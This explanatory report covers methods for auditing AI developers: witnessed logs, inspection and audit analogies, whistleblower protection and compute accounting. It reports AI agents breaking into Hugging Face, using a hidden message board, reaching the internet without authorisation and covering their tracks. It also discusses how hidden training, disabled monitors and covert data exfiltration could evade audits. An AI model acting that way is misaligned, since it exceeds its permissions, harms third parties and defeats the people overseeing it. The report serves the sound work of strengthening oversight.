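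Under Certificate Transparency, major browsers reject certificates without evidence that a log has accepted them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an impostor. AI logs lack this advantage, because an AI agent works equally well whether or not anyone logs its transcript. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes forcing every outward action through a recording checkpoint, which would prevent an agent from taking those actions unrecorded.

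### Who holds the earlier root?

Several proposals from 2026 apply these methods to AI. An outsider's protection depends largely on who holds the anchor, the copy of a past root or log entry that people check the current log against.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 keeps receipts of an AI system's policy decisions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes it as a "local evidence mechanism", with no witnesses, no public service and no way for observers to compare what they have seen. It may help a company investigate its own systems, but an outsider could not rely on it to reveal a second version of the log. *Mandato* (2026) has an outside service timestamp batches of records, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its log on a blockchain.

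*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) grades records by what protects them. At the lowest level, the hashes only agree with one another, which proves little because an attacker can fabricate a whole consistent chain. At the middle level, a signature shows who produced the record. At the top level, an independent witness has signed a statement of the chain's latest entry, its length and the time, so the producer can't later cut entries off the end without contradicting that statement. The auditor decides whether the witness counts as independent, and two different signing keys are not enough to show this because one company can hold both.

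AIREP is still experimental. It passed all its own pre-release checks, and an outsider who wrote his own verification program got the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. The project attributes the one mismatch to an error in its list of expected results. That list came with the test files, so the test was not blind. By mid-September, nobody had tested an outsider's record-producing program together with an outsider's verifier on the same version. Abak acknowledges that a dishonest witness could sign two conflicting statements and that AIREP alone would not detect it.

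### Recording every attempt

The Discovery Certification Protocol addresses a different kind of selection, the best-of-ten problem. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed it for claims that an AI research agent has found something new, and describe it in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*. Before the run, the claimant registers the task, model, budget, stopping rule and statistical analysis. Every attempt started must stay in the record, including those that time out or crash. In formal use, an independent authority would approve the registration, hold the secret final test and anchor the records before the run. Unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena, readers would then know how many registered attempts lay behind a result.

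Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two tasks with real data. In each, an agent chose experiments, saw the results and reached a score. When fresh agents repeated the work with the same kind of feedback, only 9 of 30 reached that score in one task and 16 of 30 in the other. Reporting only the original score would have hidden how often the method fails.

They also tested whether agents could reach the score without running any new experiments. None of 96 did in either task. They conclude, with 99 percent confidence, that the chance of success per attempt is at most 4.7 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean sample of transcripts, and it likewise can't rule out a small chance of success. If the true chance were 1 percent, all 96 attempts would still fail about 38 percent of the time.

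This kind of audit can be cheap. Two of the controlled trials cost $54 and $61 in model use. But Ning and colleagues collected and checked the records themselves, no independent authority took part, and they issued no formal certificates. They also amended the timeout rule for one of the two real-data tasks and reported the result under both versions; the verdict was the same. An auditor can't learn from registration what a developer tried on its own machines beforehand, although a secret final test limits how much the developer gains from such practice.

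### Unchanged does not mean true

A valid signature shows only that a record is the one its producer signed. Abak points out that someone with a valid key can still sign a false report or leave events out.

AIREP tries to limit the first problem by keeping four claims separate: that somebody made a decision, that an instruction was sent or received, that a system carried it out, and that someone observed the effect. A log showing that a developer ordered an agent to stop is no evidence that the agent stopped. Each record also includes a statement of what it does and doesn't cover, but the producer writes that statement, so a dishonest producer can falsify it.

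*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it undetected. An agent's own account gets a 0, and ordinary logs that the provider controls get a 1. A log with witnessed roots gets a 2, because outsiders would notice later tampering. But a provider can still fabricate a record before committing to it, so only records from hardware that can attest to the software it runs get a 3. When the paper's mathematical model includes such fabrication, no audit with evidence below grade 3 detects it. That result follows from how the paper defines the grades, and Ghanem and Al-Bander have not tested the scheme on real audits.

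Evidence can fully meet this standard and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases the reading had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A hash of half a page is still valid, and a witness can sign it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the producer excluded and why. If a record lacks this information, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed.

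The proposals disagree about whether an auditor can verify that a log is complete. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can do this without trusting the operator, while *Agent Flight Recorder* calls completeness "an explicit non-goal" because some events may never reach the recorder. *Mandato*'s claim is reasonable only if it means that nobody has removed an entry since the last timestamp.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a rule for what an auditor may conclude. In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The auditor first narrows this to the checkable claim that, for every such email sent with an attachment in March, a person approved the recipient and attachment before the agent sent it. If the approval log is complete, one email without an approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor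 needs an approval for every relevant email and evidence that the records include all of those emails. If the records neither support nor contradict the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

A single transcript of an agent switching off a monitor would refute a developer's claim that its agents never do so, but 200 clean transcripts would not prove the claim, even if they were drawn at random. Reading all 10,000 transcripts would not prove it either, unless the auditor also had a record of the agents' activity that the developer did not write. In Zhao's example, that record is the log of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through whether or not the agent reports it.

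## How do inspectors and insiders reveal what was never declared?

Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors find gaps in a declaration by comparing it with a source that covers the same events but that the declaring party does not control. An auditor who consults the mail gateway's log does the same.

A source can reveal a missing transcript without mentioning any wrongdoing. Suppose the developer deleted the 50 bad transcripts before committing to its list, and one of them recorded an agent logging in to a university's computer. The university's login records will show the visit, and an auditor who has them can ask for the matching transcript. The auditor's main difficulty is finding out that the university has relevant records.

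### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was using large electromagnets to try to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not enter because they held no declared material.

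The inspectors had been right about the material they checked. The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for undeclared sites and had little information about where to look.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Governments also gave them intelligence, including what an Iraqi engineer had told American forces. That June, Iraqi officials kept a team of inspectors out of a military site. The inspectors followed the equipment to a second site, where they photographed lorries driving off with parts of the magnets while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

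Four years of these inspections failed to reveal that Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a bomb after invading Kuwait in 1990. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to the crash programme and handed over more than half a million pages of documents. It had planned to make the bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that the inspectors had been checking, and to process the fuel between two of their visits.

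### Plutonium that did not match

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, only once, obtaining about 90 grams in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left from separating it, and wiped surfaces in the plant to collect dust.

The dust let them check the date. Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

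2^(t/14.3) − 1

or about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. They gave several, which indicated that it had done so in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste. If both had come from the same fuel, they would have contained the same mix of plutonium isotopes, but the mixes differed. North Korea must therefore have produced other plutonium that it had not declared. It had allowed the sampling, apparently without realising how much a laboratory could learn from the samples.

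The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. American satellite images showed two places nearby where North Korea seemed to have hidden more waste, which might have revealed the amount. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, but the next year it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, and they never established how much plutonium was missing.

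### What the Additional Protocol added

These two cases led the IAEA's board to approve a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state can sign it on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement, and more than 140 have it in force.

States that sign must declare their uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, certain research, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as their nuclear material. They must also report exports of specialised equipment. A longer declaration gives inspectors more to compare with satellite images, scientific articles and other states' reports. For example, if one country reports selling equipment to another, the buyer can't remove the sale from the seller's report.

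Inspectors can also visit more places at shorter notice, normally 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces for dust, and a particle too small to see can show whether somebody has enriched uranium. A state that cleans a building in those two hours will struggle to remove every particle.

Requiring a government to declare more can itself bring secrets out. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August the government told the IAEA that South Korean scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000.

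Even so, the IAEA can't prove that a state has nothing hidden. If a state has only the ordinary agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that the declared material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has the protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but this means only that it found no indication of undeclared material or activities in all the information it evaluated. In recent years it has reached this wider conclusion for only a little over half of the states with both agreements.

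The search has limits too. Inspectors can't roam a country freely, and they need separate approval from the board to sample air or water across a wide area. A small centrifuge plant releases very little, and much of the design work for a bomb requires no nuclear material. An Iranian exile group, not an inspector, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. A state can also refuse to sign the protocol or, as Iran did in 2021, stop applying it.

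### Checking accounts in both directions

Financial auditors check records in two directions. In vouching, the auditor picks an entry in the accounts and looks for the invoice or delivery note behind it. This tests whether the entry is true, because an invented sale should have no genuine delivery note. But vouching, like confirming a list of receivables, can't find entries that were left out. In tracing, the auditor starts with the documents and looks for the matching entries in the accounts. If a delivery note shows that goods left the warehouse on December 28 but no sale appears, the accounts are incomplete.

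Whether vouching or tracing matters more depends on what the company is tempted to do. A company that wants to look profitable may invent sales, which vouching can catch, or leave out debts, which tracing can catch. Suppliers will still want to be paid for bills the company left out of its books. To find hidden debts, auditors therefore commonly check whether any payments made in the weeks after the year ended settled bills the company already owed.

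An auditor who compares 200 transcripts with the developer's files is vouching. To trace, she would start from other evidence of the agents' work, such as a customer's complaint, a security alert or a university's login records, and look for the corresponding transcript. This works only if the starting records are complete. Companies often number delivery notes in sequence so that a missing one is obvious, but a dishonest company could renumber them, so invoices from the haulage firm that made the deliveries would be a safer place to start.

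To check a company's cash, auditors write to its bank, an independent source, because the company could forge its own bank statements. They should find the bank's address, send the request and receive the reply themselves, because anyone else who handles the letters could alter them. The bank's reply can also reveal accounts that the company did not mention. British auditors ask the bank to report every account and loan the client has with it. The standard American form has traditionally been weaker, stating that the bank need not search thoroughly for unlisted accounts. Neither form will reveal accounts at banks the auditors did not contact.

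Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how this check can fail. It claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in accounts that a trustee held for it in Asia. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not directly asked a Singapore bank about the money supposedly held there. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. The trustee's evidence appeared to come from outside because his business was separate from Wirecard, but he worked for Wirecard.

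By June 2020 the money was supposed to be at two banks in the Philippines. Both said Wirecard was not a customer and the documents naming them were false. EY refused to sign the accounts. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency a few days later. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties, and that even robust audits may not uncover collusion. The point about audits is true in general, but EY could have run a simple test by asking the bank in Singapore directly. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on certain new audits for two years.

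Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, had raised the alarm much earlier, after learning of suspected forgery there. In January 2019, 17 months before Wirecard collapsed, the Financial Times began publishing articles based on documents from the office. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists at the paper.

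### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model was behind the attack. Comparing the disclosure with OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that neither company had all the facts.

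| Date (2026) | Inside OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | – |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a cyber evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | – |
| July 5 | Staff find that someone has taken over the server that supplies software packages, and shut it down; evaluations resume two days later | – |
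| July 11–13 | OpenAI has not yet noticed the attack | Agents break into its systems |
| July 16 | – | It discloses the attack publicly, source unknown |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity | – |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in its investigation and asks for them to be replaced | It has already revoked them |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | – |

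Comparing records revealed the link between the two incidents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a presentation OpenAI gave in August, says OpenAI realised the incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials. OpenAI's report says only that it determined a likely connection after investigating and contacting Hugging Face.

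Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face learned who was responsible about ten days after the intrusion. The delay is not evidence of concealment if OpenAI noticed nothing before July 19, but that date comes from OpenAI, while anyone can check what Hugging Face published on July 16. OpenAI might well have disclosed the attack anyway, but by the time it knew enough to decide, it could no longer keep the attack itself secret.

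An auditor could have checked developers' records against the July 16 disclosure, as an accountant checks a company's books against a supplier's invoice. She could have asked each large developer whether any of its agents had contacted Hugging Face that weekend, and requested the network logs to support the answer. This would not have required any developer to confess, but each would have had to supply complete logs.

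OpenAI's report also shows why it matters whom an auditor asks. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. An auditor who asked those leaders whether agents were communicating secretly might have received an honest but wrong answer, and the staff who handled the alerts could have told her more.

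Outside records continued to add to OpenAI's account after the company published its report. OpenAI had reported that on May 13 an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* says that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had taken over two accounts and, from that day, sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this resembled an attempt to find a way in, though they saw no evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged.

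Reuters also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The count depends on what qualifies as an incident, but if the case produces a list, evaluators could compare it with what OpenAI told them.

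Victims can report only attacks that reach them and that they detect. OpenAI's agents also attacked its own research infrastructure, which no outsider could have noticed. Agents can also hide evidence on a victim's systems. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* mentions a security firm's finding that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after entering government websites without permission.

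AI developers' own safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. A smaller victim might not have been able to do that, and might never have produced a record for anyone to compare.

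### Visits, interviews and internal messages

An evaluator who has no victim's report can look for independent evidence inside the company. Unannounced visits are the method borrowed most directly from nuclear inspection, but they need adapting because two hours' notice, which leaves little time to dismantle a centrifuge, is plenty for switching a monitor back on. Visits are therefore more useful for checking things that change slowly, such as which teams exist, what systems they use and which computers the monitors cover. An evaluator could also begin by copying the settings and logs before anyone has time to tidy them. Embedded evaluators can do this more easily than visitors, because they can open the system on any morning without announcing an inspection.

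Companies have reasons to object to surprise visits, which disrupt work and may expose trade secrets unrelated to safety. The Additional Protocol allows for such concerns by letting a state cover sensitive equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of an AI audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the auditors' conclusions.

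Interviews are most useful if the developer doesn't choose who speaks. Suppose that 40 engineers work on a system and three of them know that its monitor was off for two weeks. An evaluator who interviews ten engineers at random has a 59 percent chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the ten, it can reduce the chance to zero. Interviewing a random ten, or everyone on a team, also protects the person who talks, because the company can't easily tell who mentioned the monitor. If only one engineer asks for a meeting, the company can guess who it was. OpenAI requires Apollo to involve the company when an unlisted employee gets in touch, which removes this protection from the people most likely to have something to add.

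Internal messages are a weaker independent source because the developer owns the servers, but it would struggle to edit them consistently. To hide a second research agent convincingly, it would have to remove the agent from chats, calendars, bug reports, expense claims and on-call notes without creating contradictions. Messages resemble the dust in North Korea's plant in that respect. But a company can delete old messages in bulk under an ordinary retention policy, so an evaluator should ask it early on to preserve them. Some conversations also take place on private phones. Records of chip use, covered in the next section, may be harder to clean up.

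### Protecting and paying people who speak

A secret is hard to keep when many people know it. If each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, a secret shared by 100 people has an 87 percent chance of coming out that year. With 20 people, the chance is 33 percent. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, these figures fall to 63 and 18 percent. A secret known to only three people will probably stay secret either way. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers.

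California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives some protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act or investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a hidden system has to rely on other laws or on the developer's agreement with METR. It also does not cover staff with other jobs, such as an accountant who notices bills for an undeclared project.

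Rewards can help too. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined large American fraud cases and found that employees exposed 41 percent of those in healthcare but 14 percent elsewhere. In healthcare, the government is often the customer, and a person who exposes fraud against it can claim a share of the money recovered. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because the industries differ in other ways.

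That model does not transfer easily to voluntary AI audits, because there are no penalties to share. If the developer paid the rewards, it would in effect decide which reports deserved them. A fund that several developers or a government paid into would be more credible. Rewards would also attract mistaken and malicious reports, so an evaluator should investigate a tip before relying on it. If an engineer reports that a second store of transcripts exists, the evaluator can ask to see it, look for traces of it in the network records and interview others who would have used it.

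### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The three were Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to him. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

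OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies, and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a later statement in which the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

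CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote in a post that OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, without details, although "talking to METR was my job". But he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. But in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says he believes the three fired researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

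Wang told the Journal that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, and an employee can mishandle secrets while also raising legitimate concerns. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information any of the three allegedly mishandled, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Their remaining colleagues therefore can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, and Korbak says some are now afraid to talk to evaluators at all. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations,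 and six weeks after the dismissals it announced the agreements with four evaluators.

The researchers' letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz calls this a key early test, because OpenAI would say it supported open discussion whether or not it meant it. Clear rules would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to identify. The hardest rule to write is whether OpenAI's security team may read what employees tell an evaluator. If it can, it can catch someone giving away a model design, but few employees will use that channel to report something the company wants hidden.

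## Can computing records reveal undeclared training or use?

A developer can leave a model off every list it gives an auditor, but it still needs chips to train and run that model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised AI chips for weeks or months, and serving it to the public takes many more. The developer has to buy or rent these chips and supply them with power and cooling, which leaves traces in other companies' records. An auditor who knows how many chips a developer has can work out how much computing those chips could have done and ask what the developer used it for. Tracking chip use in this way, so that unexplained use stands out, is called compute accounting.

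The total comes from the chips, not from the developer's description of its models, so if the developer omits a model, part of the total should be unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting chips would be less intrusive than tracking electricity, which has many uses besides AI, or data and algorithms, which take up very little space.

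*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early version of the whole method. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of whatever part of a model was in their memory. Developers would keep records of how they trained each model, and countries that make chips would track where each chip went. Shavit presented this as a high-level plan with unsolved problems, and researchers have since tested some of its parts.

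The method has five steps: count the chips, record what each was doing, match the records to declared work, re-run a random part of that work, and investigate whatever remains unexplained.

### Counting the chips

An auditor can start from records that the developer does not control, such as manufacturers' sales and cloud companies' invoices, and check that each chip appears in the developer's inventory. She can then visit the data centres and look for a sample of the chips. Developers have less reason to resist this than most requests because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a list of chips is less sensitive than a record of their use, which would contain model weights and algorithms.

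The count may still miss some chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his plan needed, and that governments might not be able to find them. Auditing one company should be easier than counting a whole country's chips, because AI chips cost so much that they are hard to leave out of the company's accounts.

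### Recording what each chip was doing

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips used 8,000 of them for an undeclared training run. If every chip kept snapshots, an inspector who examined 36 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 8,000. The inspector would then ask for the training records that match the snapshot, and the developer would have none to show. But the chip's own software takes the snapshots, so the inspector first has to know that nobody has altered that software. The next section discusses this problem.

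A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, and flagged anything different. It had no examples of training to learn from, but it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

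This works only if the monitor learns from good recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm sounded almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Recordings contaminated with training were more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising false alarms during declared work that would reveal the mistake. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with training that looks as much like permitted work as possible.

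An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and computing unrelated to AI also set it off. Kimpson also tested just one chip and one small model, and did not tailor the disguised training to the detector. He cites two other 2026 tests, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, in which programs learned to recognize training from examples. The programs distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 percent for some disguised training that was not among their examples.

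*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether training can be detected from the power supply of a whole data centre, because fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job. Chips that train a model together compute briefly, then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. In simulations, a program that followed this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

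The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. A cheap power meter might therefore greatly increase the computing needed to hide training, even where hiding it remains possible. But all the power traces were simulated, and training accounted for 90 percent of the data centre's peak AI power in the main test and at least 20 percent in the others. A run on 8 percent of the chips would be harder to detect.

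Network monitoring records what enters and leaves a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposed "digital perimeters" that commit a developer to a record of a cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would do this by hashing all the traffic and sending only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector could later pick some hashes at random and require the developer to produce the original data in a secure facility. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such challenges would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

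Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden computing out of the building, but it would not directly detect the computing itself. Results might still get out because models often give slightly different answers when an inspector repeats a computation. She has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a developer could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large cluster could send out a terabyte this way, enough for a large model, in under three days.

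### Matching and re-running declared work

The auditor next adds up how much computing the declared work should have taken. For training, a common rule of thumb is that the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the values that training sets) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, about 5,800 chips would finish the training in 30 days.

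A developer could make any number of chips appear to be in use by declaring training that never happened, so the auditor must also check that the declared training took place. One way to do this is proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training, and records which data it used between them. The auditor repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares her result with the saved copy. If the two differ too much, she rejects the proof.

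*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that repeating every stage would mean training the whole model again. The auditor therefore repeats only some stages, chosen at random after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stages are false. Re-running 60 stages would catch at least one false stage about 96 percent of the time, using 6 percent of the original computing. If only one stage is false, the chance falls to 6 percent. Re-running a sample of stages is therefore much better at detecting an invented training run than a brief departure from an honest one.

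Rules about AI may also depend on what a model learned from, for example whether its training data included instructions for cyberattacks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to check a developer's claims about training data. One check uses the unusually good performance that a model temporarily shows on examples it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data that the developer says came immediately before it, the claim is doubtful. Another check requires the developer to commit in advance to the number that determines the random choices in training, so it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. The checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known from research on proof of learning.

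Developers use much of their computing to adapt finished models and answer requests, and re-running can verify this work too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt a model they cannot inspect. The company divides the model's layers into blocks, records the values passing between blocks and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer can later choose any block and have a protected processor repeat that part of the calculation. An auditor could use the same procedure.

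A developer will not want to hand over checkpoints for re-running, because they contain some of its most valuable secrets. Rounding can also make the same calculation come out slightly differently, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. The rounding problem may be getting easier to solve. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that models can already give exactly repeatable answers on the same hardware with the same software and settings. They also say that DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model with little apparent loss of speed.

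### What an 8 percent gap could hide

Suppose the auditor has done all this for a developer with 100,000 chips, and the declared work accounts for 92 percent of their use over 30 days. That sounds thorough, but the rest is equivalent to 8,000 chips running all month. At 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, they could do

8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations.

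This is roughly 40 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4, which is commonly estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the gap persisted, the hidden chips would reach that total in about 76 days.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a hidden run of this size would probably not match today's best models. But training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and a developer could also use it to train an existing model further. How much the gap matters depends on what the auditor wants to rule out. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the 8,000 chips would need about a year to reach that. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations in a month, the auditor would have to explain more than 99 percent of the chips' use.

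The gap may only reflect the auditor's assumption that the declared work ran at 40 percent utilisation. If the true figure was 36.8 percent, the same work would have kept all 100,000 chips busy. Baker and colleagues list predicting utilisation as an unsolved problem.

A power meter would not reliably reveal undeclared computing either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip to calculate how much hidden computing a meter cannot rule out. The energy used per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the format of the numbers. Even when the inspector knows the format of the declared work, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of two, so the same reading fits different amounts of computing.

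If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, their upper limit on hidden work, as a multiple of that capacity, is approximately

the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h).

The first expression rises with h because more declared work leaves more doubt about how much energy it should have taken. The second falls because a busier chip has less time for other work. It starts at 2 because hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. The two are equal at h = 0.42, where the limit peaks at 1.16. In the worst case, then, a meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared format if it did nothing else. This limit may be too pessimistic, but an experiment confirmed that hidden work of at least 0.41 is possible.

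Re-running the declared work lowers the limit to 0.34, but only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for finding it is ready for use. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the power the chip uses for everything besides computing, the limit falls to 0.059. The hidden run in the example uses 3.2 percent of the cluster's peak capacity (8 percent of the chips at 40 percent utilisation), so it would fit within even the lowest limit. These figures come from one model of chip and may not hold for a whole data centre, but they suggest that an auditor can't rely on electricity use alone to find a hidden run of this size.

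Once the auditor believes a gap is real, she has to find out what caused it. It could have many innocent causes, including abandoned experiments, unlabelled jobs, and broken chips. Failures alone would create many untidy records. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At about the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 interruptions a day.

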